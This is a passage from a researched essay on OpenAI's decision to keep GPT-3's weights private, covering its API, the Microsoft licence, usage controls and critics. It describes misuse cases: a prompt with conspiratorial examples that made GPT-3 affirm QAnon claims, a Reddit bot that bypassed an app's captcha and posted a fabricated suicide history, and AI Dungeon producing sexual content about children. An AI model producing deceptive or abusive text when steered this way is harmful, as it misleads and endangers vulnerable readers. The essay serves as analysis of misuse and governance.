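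Zelikman even defended some of the alarm that Lipton disliked. He doubted that the AI field could regulate itself and wanted new laws, which he thought would need public attention. A plain refusal to release the model would attract more attention than a promise to wait several months. His case is therefore hard to reconcile with careful public communication. Lipton agreed that the field needed a serious discussion of malicious use, but told a reader of his blog that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start one.

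Shevlane describes a paper in which three Salesforce researchers rejected the idea of restraint itself. They wrote it to accompany their language model, CTRL, and argued that laboratories should not be the main focus of regulation, because a model's effects depend on what people do with it afterwards. They estimated that training a large language model cost between $50,000 and $250,000, while fine-tuning one for a new task could cost as little as $3. They also thought that scientists could not be expected to hold back their own work.

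Robin drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in cost. Robin argued that because few groups can pay for the original training, those groups have an unusual chance to influence how people use the model, and they give up that chance when they publish the weights. Shevlane finds the Salesforce argument partly circular because it justifies a lack of restraint by claiming that scientists cannot restrain themselves.

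The practice had some effect on how other laboratories behaved. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check for possible misuse before publishing. They did not agree, but a leader at a major laboratory left wanting to look into adding such a check. Salesforce later worked through a list of questions from the Partnership on AI before it released CTRL. It kept its answers confidential, and Shevlane considers its claim to have drawn on the values of wider society more theatrical than real. But the company defended its release in public and discussed the risks, which Google had not done with BERT ten months earlier.

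## Why was GPT-3 offered only through an API?

OpenAI said it sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it because it needed the money, few people could afford to run such a large model, and it wanted to be able to cut off anyone who misused it. The model's size was a good reason to offer a service but did not require OpenAI to keep the weights private. Money and control over misuse were better reasons to keep them private. Ten months before the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI had already said it would license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

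### From non-profit to "capped profit"

On 11 March 2019, 25 days after it announced GPT-2, OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff in the coming years.

*How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) describes why donations no longer seemed enough. Elon Musk, the biggest early donor, had reduced his commitment in 2018. Rivals such as Google owned cloud computing businesses and did not have to pay market rates for servers. Researchers were also expensive, and OpenAI paid one, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016.

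OpenAI called the new company "capped-profit". Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the original non-profit, whose board still controlled the company. Only a minority of the board's members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

At this point OpenAI said it would work on "new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to figure out how to earn a return only after it had built safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). In May 2019 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by TechTalks that OpenAI had "no current plans to make revenue".

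TechCrunch wrote that readers would now be "much more justified in attributing a profit motive" to OpenAI's work. It also quoted Jack Clark saying OpenAI had been discussing the change with everyone involved for more than a year, so the plan already existed when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Many people suspected at the time that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 partly to license it later, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020). But OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, more than three months after Microsoft invested, and so gave up most of what it could have charged for the model.

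The profit cap lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this as a business that must advance its stated mission and consider all its stakeholders. Investors can now earn unlimited returns, according to The Batch, and Microsoft owns 27% of the company, slightly more than the non-profit's 26%.

### Microsoft's first billion

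Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI on 22 July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its only cloud provider and that the two companies would develop new supercomputing technology together. Kahn pointed out that some of the money was therefore likely to return to Microsoft as payment for computing. MIT Technology Review later reported that part of the investment was credit for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

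Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, wrote in the announcement that the most obvious way to cover the cost of computing was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI planned instead to license some of the technologies it developed on the way to AGI. When Kahn asked how this fitted OpenAI's founding promise to work free of financial pressure, Brockman replied that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would not do so if it went against the mission.

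OpenAI did not say which technologies it would license, but it had now told the public that it expected to charge for some of its work, and few companies would pay for a model they could download for free. Eleven months later, it did launch a product, the API.

### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as the full GPT-2. OpenAI used nearly the same design and again trained the model only to predict the next piece of text, but with far more text and computing power. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the larger model was much better at picking up a task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it.

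In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li illustrates this with translation. The user writes a short description of the task, then some English words with their French equivalents, such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", and finally the word "cheese" on its own. The most likely continuation is "fromage". The examples don't change the model's weights and affect its output only while they are in the prompt. GPT-3's prompts could hold 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words), which was usually enough for 10 to 100 examples, while fine-tuning typically needed thousands.

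Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no examples, one example and several examples. The table compares its scores with those OpenAI reported for GPT-2.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: predict the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| CoQA: answer questions about a document (scored out of 100) | 55 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
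| Natural Questions: answer factual questions from memory | 4% | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |

On LAMBADA, giving GPT-3 a single example lowered its score. Brown and colleagues thought the model might need several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank format. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 71.2% with several examples and beat systems fine-tuned for the test.

GPT-3 also had weaknesses. When it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. According to Li, it always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but it was right less than 10% of the time with five-digit numbers.

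In the test most relevant to misuse, people read news articles of about 200 words and judged whether GPT-3 or a human had written them. They were right only about 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. With articles by the smallest model in the GPT-3 family, they were right 76% of the time. Brown and colleagues called GPT-3's ability to write text that people struggled to tell from human writing "a concerning milestone".

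GPT-3's ability to learn from examples also made it much easier to sell as a service. A business that wanted GPT-2 to do a particular job well usually had to fine-tune it, which required the weights and someone who could train a model. With GPT-3, a programmer could often get a useful result by typing a few examples into the prompt. OpenAI could therefore use a single copy of the model to serve customers with very different needs, without giving any of them the weights.

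### The launch and the three reasons

OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, a trial for selected users. VentureBeat reported that access would be free for the first two months. Early users included Reddit, the study website Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who had worked on GPT-2.

OpenAI answered the obvious question, why it had not published the models, with three reasons:

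- Selling the technology would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- Many of the models were very large, took a lot of expertise to develop and deploy, and were very expensive to run. Only larger companies could easily benefit from them, and an API would help smaller ones.
- It could respond to misuse more easily, and could begin with a few users and broaden access over time.

### Did the need for revenue require closed weights?

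GPT-3 cost far more to train than GPT-2. Li, who worked for the cloud company Lambda, estimated the cost from the number of calculations in the training run, about 3.14 × 10²³. A V100, the type of GPU that OpenAI used, could in theory do 28 trillion of these a second:

- time on one GPU: 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹³) = about 11 billion seconds, or 355 years
- cost at $1.50 an hour: 355 years × 365 days × 24 hours × $1.50 = about $4.7 million, which Li gave as $4.6 million

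VentureBeat put the cost of training GPT-3 at more than $12 million but did not explain the figure. Li's estimate of $4.6 million assumed that the GPUs always ran at full speed and were rented at the lowest available price, so the true cost of renting them was probably higher. Even $4.6 million is about 90 times Howard's $50,000 estimate for GPT-2, and neither estimate includes failed experiments or salaries.

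OpenAI wanted to train still larger models and had a good commercial reason to keep GPT-3 private. If it had published the weights under a standard open-source licence, Google or Amazon could have run the model on their own servers and sold access to it. They could have charged less than OpenAI because they would not have had to recover the cost of training.

GPT-3 could be cheap to run as a service once it had enough customers. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents. The large expenses were training the model and buying or renting the GPUs, and a provider could spread those across all its customers.

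OpenAI could have protected much of this revenue while still sharing the weights, for example by giving them to universities under a licence that banned commercial use. Some copies would probably have leaked, but a large cloud company would have taken a serious legal risk by selling access to a leaked copy. The need for revenue explains why OpenAI did not make GPT-3 free for everyone, but it is a weaker explanation for why outside researchers could not have the weights on any terms.

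### Was GPT-3 too large to give away?

Running a model quickly normally requires holding all its parameters in GPU memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the number of bytes used to store each one. Four bytes per parameter was common in 2020, but two are usually precise enough to run a trained model.

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350GB at two bytes each. Until shortly before the launch, the best server GPU had 32GB of memory, so a user would have needed at least eleven, plus some spare memory for the text that the model was processing. A newer GPU with 40GB reduced the number to nine. The full GPT-2 takes up only 6GB even at four bytes per parameter, and *The economic trade-offs of large language models* (2023) describes tests that ran it on a single 16GB GPU.

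At Li's low price of $1.50 an hour, eleven GPUs would cost $16.50 an hour, or nearly $12,000 for a month of continuous use. A large company or well-funded laboratory could afford this, but a student or small start-up probably could not. The user would also have to split the model across the GPUs and coordinate them. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that models of this size were "both expensive and inconvenient" to run.

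OpenAI was right that many people would get more from an API than from a 350GB file, but it could have released both. Small businesses would still have used the service, while universities and companies with enough GPUs could have run their own copies. Other cloud companies might also have offered GPT-3 to small businesses, perhaps more cheaply.

Outsiders later showed that they could run a model of this size. *Flash-LLM* (2023) ran Meta's OPT-175B, which has as many parameters as GPT-3, on four newer GPUs, while the ordinary software used for comparison ran on eight. Its method relies on many of the model's weights being zero.

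The size argument also fails to explain why OpenAI withheld the smaller versions of GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes, and seven of them would have fitted on one 32GB GPU:

| Model | Parameters | Memory at two bytes per parameter | 32GB GPUs needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2, for comparison | 1.5 billion | 3GB | 1 |
| Smallest GPT-3 | 125 million | 0.25GB | 1 |
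| Fourth-largest GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 5.4GB | 1 |
| Third-largest GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13.4GB | 1 |
| Second-largest GPT-3 | 13 billion | 26GB | 1 |
| Full GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350GB | 11 |

When OpenAI described the GPT-3 decision to the US government in 2024, it quoted its 2020 statements about revenue and misuse but not the one about size.

### Did the risk of misuse require closed weights?

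OpenAI had released GPT-2 after finding little misuse, and its evidence was no more alarming by May 2020. Brown and colleagues reported fewer experiments with malicious uses since the spring of 2019, and no successful ones. They judged that the threat from people with low or moderate skills was "not immediate". Professional analysts whom OpenAI consulted about state-backed groups had seen no noticeable change in the groups' operations since GPT-2. The analysts thought language models might not be worth a large investment because the models were still hard to control.

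People still had to check GPT-3's output, as they did GPT-2's, but Brown and colleagues expected researchers to build models consistent enough to interest malicious users. GPT-3 was also much better than GPT-2 at writing and at following examples, so a year of reassuring evidence about GPT-2 did not prove that GPT-3 was safe.

This uncertainty was a sound reason to keep the full model's weights private at first. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, from small models to large ones, but it could not take back any model it had released. Through the API, it could offer GPT-3 to a small group of customers first, expand access as it learned how they used the model, and reverse a decision that turned out badly.

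The size of GPT-3 weakens the case somewhat, because the cost that kept small businesses from running the model would also have kept out most spammers. Fine-tuning, which the Middlebury researchers had used to imitate extremists, would have required even more hardware. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores extra numbers to calculate each adjustment. For GPT-3 that comes to 2,800GB, or 88 GPUs with 32GB each. But a government could have paid for this, and someone with the weights could have set up a service for people without GPUs. Shevlane calls this kind of hardware barrier "the compute moat".

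Safety is a much weaker explanation for why OpenAI kept the smallest GPT-3 models private. Four of the eight GPT-3 models had fewer parameters than the full GPT-2, which anyone could already download. OpenAI had trained them on much more text, so they may have written better than GPT-2 models of the same size. But it is hard to see why a model with 125 million parameters needed tighter control than a public one with 1.5 billion. If OpenAI had published it, the company would have lost some control and perhaps a few customers, but it would have added very little to what a propagandist could already do.

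### What Microsoft received

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) described the agreement more modestly, as a licence for Microsoft's own products and services, and said that API customers would notice no difference. By then OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API.

The customers OpenAI accepted could only send text to GPT-3 and receive text back. But Microsoft alone would have access to the underlying code, MIT Technology Review reported, and could build the model into its products and modify it freely. GeekWire reported that Microsoft would also have access to the "underlying advances". These reports do not mention the weights, but Microsoft could hardly have modified GPT-3 without them. The companies did not disclose the terms of their deal (InfoQ, 2020), so the public could not tell how much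 Microsoft had paid or whether OpenAI could object to a particular use.

Microsoft first used GPT-3 in Power Apps, its tool for building business software, to turn ordinary language into code. It later offered the model to selected customers of its cloud service, with monitoring for abuse, according to The Batch's *GPT-3 for All*.

Of the reasons OpenAI gave, raising revenue best fits the licence. OpenAI had described this arrangement in July 2019 and named Microsoft as the partner. Exclusivity was also commercially valuable because it prevented Google or Amazon from offering the same model.

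Licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft is harder to reconcile with the other two reasons, access and safety. OpenAI had said that large companies were the ones that could already benefit from a model this size, yet it gave the fullest access to one of the largest companies in the world. Sharing GPT-3 with a single company was certainly less risky than publishing it, and Microsoft had the staff to monitor how people used it. But if safety had been the only consideration, OpenAI could have licensed the model to any organisation that met its conditions for security and monitoring, including universities, rather than only to its largest investor.

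Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, wrote on Twitter that it was now "essentially captured by Microsoft", according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI's GPT-3*. The available evidence didn't support a claim that strong, since the non-profit board still controlled the company and OpenAI still sold GPT-3 through its own API. But the exclusive licence did give Microsoft a kind of access that other customers couldn't get, however responsibly they behaved.

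### Safety or money?

Some of OpenAI's founders expected to become less open long before they had anything to sell. In January 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI began, Sutskever wrote to Musk and other leaders that it would make sense to share less as they came closer to building powerful AI. He was responding to an argument that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group build a dangerous system. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup."

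The email is good evidence that OpenAI's safety argument against full openness predates 2020. It also shows that OpenAI's leaders valued openness partly for practical reasons, because Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right short-term strategy for recruiting researchers. But he was writing about systems far more powerful than GPT-3, and OpenAI published the email in 2024 to defend itself in a dispute with Musk.

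Other accounts suggest that Microsoft's investment made selling the technology more urgent. MIT Technology Review reported that, in the months after the investment, Altman began telling staff that OpenAI needed to commercialise its technology to continue its work. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, told PBS that OpenAI "had to have some kind of commercialization plan" because it had just received $1 billion. She also said she had found the organisation competitive and secretive, contrary to its public image.

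The deal also caused a dispute with Dario Amodei, who led the research on GPT-3. In its Charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any developer that was closer to building AGI safely. Protecting this promise was Amodei's main safety demand during the negotiations with Microsoft, according to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto a merger that the promise might require. *OpenAI #16*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei as recalling that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". According to the same New Yorker investigation, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and then made another colleague confirm this to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this exchange.

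Amodei now runs a rival company, and his account is only indirect evidence about the API because the dispute was about mergers, not the release of models. But it suggests that a year before it launched GPT-3, OpenAI had accepted a limit on one of its safety commitments in return for money.

*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book, describes how hard it was to separate safety from commercial motives inside OpenAI. Much of the work behind the company's commercial success had begun as safety research, including its studies of how language models improve with size. Many employees who worried about catastrophic risks later felt that Altman had used their work for the opposite purpose. OpenAI's leaders took the API's success as a sign that they should commercialise their large models further, according to SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to the book.

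OpenAI's licensing plans would probably have kept the full GPT-3 private even if nobody had worried about misuse. If OpenAI had not needed revenue, it might still have withheld the largest model for a time over misuse concerns, but its reasoning for GPT-2 would have favoured publishing at least the smaller ones.

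## How did OpenAI police the use of GPT-3, and what did critics object to?

OpenAI gradually gave customers access to GPT-3's API, reviewed each app built on it before the app opened to the public, and could close any account. It stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model. But it sometimes learned of problems late, because many people used GPT-3 through other developers' software. Critics objected that OpenAI alone decided who could study the model and what anyone could do with it, and that outsiders could not properly check how it worked.

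### How the controls worked

In 2020, developers who wanted to use GPT-3 had to fill in a form about their background and reasons for wanting access. OpenAI put applicants on a waiting list, admitted them in batches and monitored how they used the model, according to DevPath's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. Those accepted could test prompts in an interface called the Playground and write software that used the API.

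They could not yet offer that software to the public. OpenAI first carried out a "production review" of every application, in which it asked:

- whether it currently supported this kind of use
- how open-ended the application was
- how risky it was
- how the developer planned to deal with misuse
- who would be using it

OpenAI paid particular attention to open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A spammer could use such an application almost as freely as the API itself, but would get little out of a tool that only summarises meeting notes. OpenAI suggested safety measures such as having a person check the text, restricting who could use the application, limiting its topics, filtering its output and capping the length of prompts and replies. It also set quotas on how much text customers could process and how quickly.

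Once an application was live, OpenAI could cut it off for causing harm, including harassment, deception, radicalisation, astroturfing and spam. OpenAI could also cut off developers who meant no harm but had done too little to stop their users from causing it.

OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards had made this possible. It still reviewed apps before they went live and monitored them for misuse, and it offered developers a free content filter. Its published list of banned content covered hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware.

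### Did OpenAI build the tool it had warned about?

Seven months before the API opened, Solaiman and colleagues had called "a public-facing API for producing synthetic text at scale" a substantial threat. They thought the need for people to oversee a model's output gave someone a reason to build an easy interface that did the hard part. They compared such a service to LOIC, a program that lets people with little skill join attacks that flood a website with traffic.

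OpenAI's API made text generation easy in this way, but in 2020 access was limited, and OpenAI could see who its customers were and what they sent. For direct customers, the controls were a reasonable answer to the warning.

OpenAI's controls were weaker against people who used GPT-3 through a developer's application. By spring 2021 developers had built more than 300 such applications, according to The Batch, and people could use them without applying to OpenAI. If an application was open-ended and its developer failed to catch an abuser, the abuser had something close to the public text generator that Solaiman and colleagues had described.

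### Borrowed access and a bot on Reddit

Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, got around the waiting list in August 2020 by asking a doctoral student who had access to run his prompts. He supplied a headline and introduction, chose the best of several articles GPT-3 wrote, and posted it on a blog under a false name with very little editing. His first post, on overthinking and productivity, reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) reports that the blog had 26,000 views in a week. The stunt did no obvious harm, but OpenAI had vetted only the doctoral student, not Porr, who wrote the prompts.

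A more troubling case followed within weeks, when a Reddit account called thegentlemetre spent more than a week posting about once a minute on AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million users. Philip Winston, a writer, noticed that the replies were too long for a person to have written so quickly, and said on another forum that he suspected GPT-3. A second Reddit user recognised the style of Philosopher AI, a GPT-3 application that answers questions in up to six paragraphs. Its developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed to Gizmodo that someone had reverse-engineered his iPhone app to skip the captcha, a test meant to block bots.

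Much of what the bot wrote was harmless, but it also promoted conspiracy theories about the Illuminati. When someone asked formerly suicidal people for advice, it replied with a made-up history of suicidal thoughts and said its parents and teachers had saved its life. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported that the reply had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt responses.

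Philosopher AI already had a length limit and a test for bots, but one determined user got past both. Members of the public discovered the bot before Ayfer did, and neither news report mentions any action by OpenAI. The case also shows the advantage of a hosted model. Once Ayfer knew, he fixed the app and the posts stopped. If the bot's owner had been running a downloaded model, Reddit could have banned the account, but nobody else could have stopped the owner from generating more text.

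### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon was a text adventure game in which players typed what their characters did and a language model continued the story. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched it in December 2019 with GPT-2 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. The game was extremely open-ended, and OpenAI promoted it as an example of what GPT-3 could do.

In April 2021, OpenAI used a new monitoring system and found that some players were prompting Latitude's game to write sexual scenes involving children. It told Latitude to act immediately. Until then, OpenAI had required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but had exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

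Latitude gives a slightly different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, writing that it noticed players publishing such stories in early 2021 and approached OpenAI itself. It says OpenAI then changed its content policy to ban this material and gave Latitude very little time to build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked much of the sex and fantasy violence in ordinary adventures. Players had already pointed out in the game's first months, when it still ran on GPT-2, that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

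Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that Latitude switched on its filter on 26 April without telling players. The filter was crude, and one complaint was that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set it off. Latitude's software also banned some players by mistake, and its staff began reading private stories that the filter had flagged. Players were furious. Around the same time, one of them found a security flaw that had exposed every story in the game. He analysed 188,000 of the stories and found that 31% contained words suggesting sexual content, though this figure does not show how many involved children.

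Latitude had banned some players for forbidden scenes that they had not asked for. The software had written these scenes on its own because it had been trained on unsafe text. Members of the game's community found some of this text in the data that Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. When they reported it, Latitude removed the text and trained a new model. It then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from unsafe text too.

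In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories and made a new arrangement with OpenAI, described in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. When a player's request set off OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send it to one of its own models instead. OpenAI no longer had to generate text that broke its rules, and players could keep writing legal adult fiction under Latitude's policies. Latitude later switched its main AI provider.

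OpenAI did make a customer address a serious abuse, which it could not have done with a published model. But this took nine months after GPT-3 was added to the game, and another model was allowed to write much of the other blocked content. Fortune later interviewed 18 AI developers and founders about a growing market in uncensored chat services, some of which offer sexual role-play involving children. It found that OpenAI had spurred this market and Meta's release of Llama, a downloadable model, had then accelerated it. An API provider can control its own service, but it has little influence over the rest of the market once good enough models are available elsewhere.

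### Project December and the right to refuse customers

Project December was a website where anyone with $5 could talk to a chatbot or design their own. Its creator, the game designer Jason Rohrer, did not have permission to use GPT-3. A Twitter follower had sent him a login for the private beta, as Jason Fagone reported in the San Francisco Chronicle's *The Jessica Simulation*. Rohrer opened the site in the summer of 2020. That September a Canadian writer, Joshua Barbeau, used it to create a simulation of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, and talked to it for ten hours.

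Rohrer told the podcast DevNews that the project had survived only by "flying under OpenAI's radar". OpenAI noticed the project in 2021 and asked him to record conversations and flag unsafe ones. He refused, calling this a gross violation of privacy. On 1 September 2021 he tweeted that OpenAI had emailed him a "death sentence" for Samantha, his best-known chatbot. Ten days later, according to Gadgets 360 (2021), he accused the company of searching all its customers' prompts for the chatbot's name so it could close matching accounts.

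Rohrer thought that adults should be free to decide what they typed into their own computers, and that OpenAI should not act as "morality police". By his account, OpenAI worried that a chatbot might encourage a depressed person to commit suicide or tell someone how to vote. He found the voting example silly. A columnist for The Next Web (2021) sided with OpenAI, dismissing Project December as snake oil that the company had no duty to support.

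OpenAI was entitled to close an account that Rohrer should never have had, and its concern about suicide was reasonable because some people were using the site while in real distress. Rohrer's point about privacy is also strong. Barbeau's conversations were very private, and AI Dungeon's players had just had strangers read their stories. But OpenAI could not enforce its rules on private conversations without inspecting them. Grieving people and fraudsters alike can avoid this inspection by running a downloaded model.

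Developers also had less choice than the customers of an ordinary business. Rohrer had connected his site to GPT-J, a freely available model from the research group EleutherAI, but he considered GPT-3 the most powerful text generator available. When only one company sells the best model, its terms of service work rather like a law for everyone who needs it. OpenAI's terms were also still changing. In 2022 the company admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy covering it.

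### What misuse did OpenAI find?

In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) of the Middlebury Institute found that GPT-3 needed far less preparation than GPT-2 to produce extremist text. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist writing had taken them 10 to 12 hours, and the resulting model could write only in the style of its source texts. With GPT-3, they typed a few examples and got extremist forum threads, manifestos and social media comments in seconds, including some in Russian. They reported only what it wrote on the first or second attempt, to avoid overstating its ability.

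In one experiment, the researchers asked GPT-3 whether the anonymous leader of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, was a military intelligence official. It answered that there was no evidence for this. The researchers then added three questions with conspiratorial answers to the prompt and asked again. This time GPT-3 answered yes and described the leader as a senior government insider. The prompt had made it answer as a believer would, using information from its original training and without any further training.

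McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's safeguards strong and thought the main danger would come from copies of GPT-3 without them. However, they had tested the model and not the safeguards, using OpenAI's API with its permission to generate the extremist text. In 2020, protection against this kind of misuse depended heavily on OpenAI choosing the right customers and noticing what they did, because GPT-3 itself would generate such text when prompted.

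CSET, Georgetown University's centre for research on security and technology, described a later study at the university which suggested that GPT-3 suited extremists better than moderates. GPT-3 produced more consistent headlines when given extreme examples to imitate than when given neutral ones. It was less reliable at writing a whole article in a particular newspaper's style, and did better with a person's help.

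OpenAI's experience differed from what either group had feared. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), eight OpenAI employees wrote that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3. It had designed its rules mainly to catch political disinformation, but it also met many kinds of abuse it had not expected or had thought would be rare, such as spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies.

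OpenAI also found that one of its controls, a cap on the length of GPT-3's replies, addressed the wrong risk. It had set the cap because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. Relaxing the cap for a few customers made little difference to how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be a greater risk. The Reddit bot had already shown how well GPT-3 could write comments that were well within a length limit.

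This is the best evidence that the API worked as a safety measure, since OpenAI could detect abuse, stop it and change its rules. Nobody could have done all of that with GPT-2. But OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or an estimate of how many it had missed, and said only that it was looking into sharing statistics. The number of cases alone would not show what share of abusers OpenAI caught.

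OpenAI's 2024 claim to have disrupted state-backed hackers is better evidence for hosting models in general than for the GPT-3 controls, because the hackers were using later models. Catching some of them was an advance, since OpenAI could barely observe such groups in 2019. OpenAI did not say in the submission how long the hackers had been using its models before it found them.

### Could independent researchers study GPT-3?

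The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, well-known critics of language models, could not get access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, so a colleague who had access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their 157 tests for them. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, they argued that GPT-3 wrote fluently but understood so little that "you can never really trust what it says" (Marcus and Davis, 2020). They also complained that OpenAI had not given them research access despite its name.

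OpenAI had an academic access programme, which supplied GPT-3 to the Middlebury team and to researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. But the programme began with a very small number of researchers out of tens of thousands of applicants, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. With so many applicants, the refusal of Marcus and Davis does not prove that OpenAI was avoiding critics. Still, the company chose which scientists could examine its product and which questions they should ask first, and Marcus and Davis had to depend on a favour.

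Even researchers with access had trouble checking one another's results. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of *T*, the software raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to one. If a model gives "banana" a probability of 50% and "orange" 25%, it picks "banana" twice as often as "orange" at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, which Summers-Stay used for most of the tests, the ratio rises to 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, and at zero the model always picks "banana".

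In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis also reported results at a temperature of zero, so that another researcher could enter the same prompt and get the same answer. This works only if the model stays the same, but OpenAI had said at the launch that it was constantly upgrading its technology.

The blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports a change in GPT-3's answers about a supposed correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. When the author first asked GPT-3 to explain the correlation, it gave a different absurd answer each time, including one about the prices of corn and krill. When the author tried again later, it gave the same sensible reply every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. The title suggests that OpenAI had corrected the model on questions its critics had published.

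A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI was by then offering new versions of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions, and these may have been better at such questions. A researcher with the weights of both the old and new versions could have tested each on the old questions and then on new, unpublished ones. API users could also try new questions, but they had no copy of the 2020 model for comparison.

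OpenAI welcomed papers about the API, but its *Sharing & publication policy* said that the company might "take appropriate actions to protect our users" when research concerned security or misuse. This could mean only fixing a flaw, and the policy was much looser than the requirement that GPT-2 partners get written approval. Still, researchers who depend on a company's servers may hesitate to annoy it.

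### Biased and abusive output

Wired and several AI researchers got GPT-3 to produce antisemitic comments and extremist propaganda soon after the launch. OpenAI wrote that its models had biases that would appear in their text, and that it was giving developers guidelines and building tools to help. When it ended the waiting list more than a year later, it acknowledged that its improvements had not solved the problem, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

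Part of the cause was the training data. In its 2022 account, OpenAI wrote that it had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered out toxic text as aggressively as it might have. It then built a commercial service on the model. Keeping the weights private did not remove what the model had already learned, though filters could catch some of the toxic text in its output.

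Rohrer argued against cleaning the training data too thoroughly. He said a model trained without any racist writing cannot play the villain in a satire about Nazi Germany or discuss the American Civil War properly. OpenAI also acknowledged that filtering can introduce new biases. Another way to reduce the problem was to train GPT-3 further, after its initial training on unfiltered text, to follow instructions. OpenAI reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred the resulting models and that these models were less likely to write something harmful or false.

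A clear advantage of the API over published weights was that OpenAI could offer every customer a better model at once, while downloaded copies of an old model don't change. But replacing the model also made earlier research hard to repeat. OpenAI could have upgraded the model and kept that research repeatable by guaranteeing researchers access to old versions for a set period.

### "Open" in name only?

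Elon Musk called OpenAI "captured" because of Microsoft's exclusive licence, which also conflicted with the company's name. Rohrer later called the name ironic because OpenAI had locked down its technology so tightly.

OpenAI could fairly answer that the licence took nothing away from its API customers. It also made the API much more widely available over time, and after November 2021 most people on the waiting list could use GPT-3 within minutes. Anyone who took "open" to mean widely available then had less to complain about, although developers in unsupported countries still could not sign up.

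The change did not help people who took "open" to mean that outsiders could inspect the technology. Microsoft could study and modify GPT-3 to improve its own products, but scientists who wanted to know why it gave a particular answer could only send it more prompts.

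## Did these decisions make closed weights the norm?

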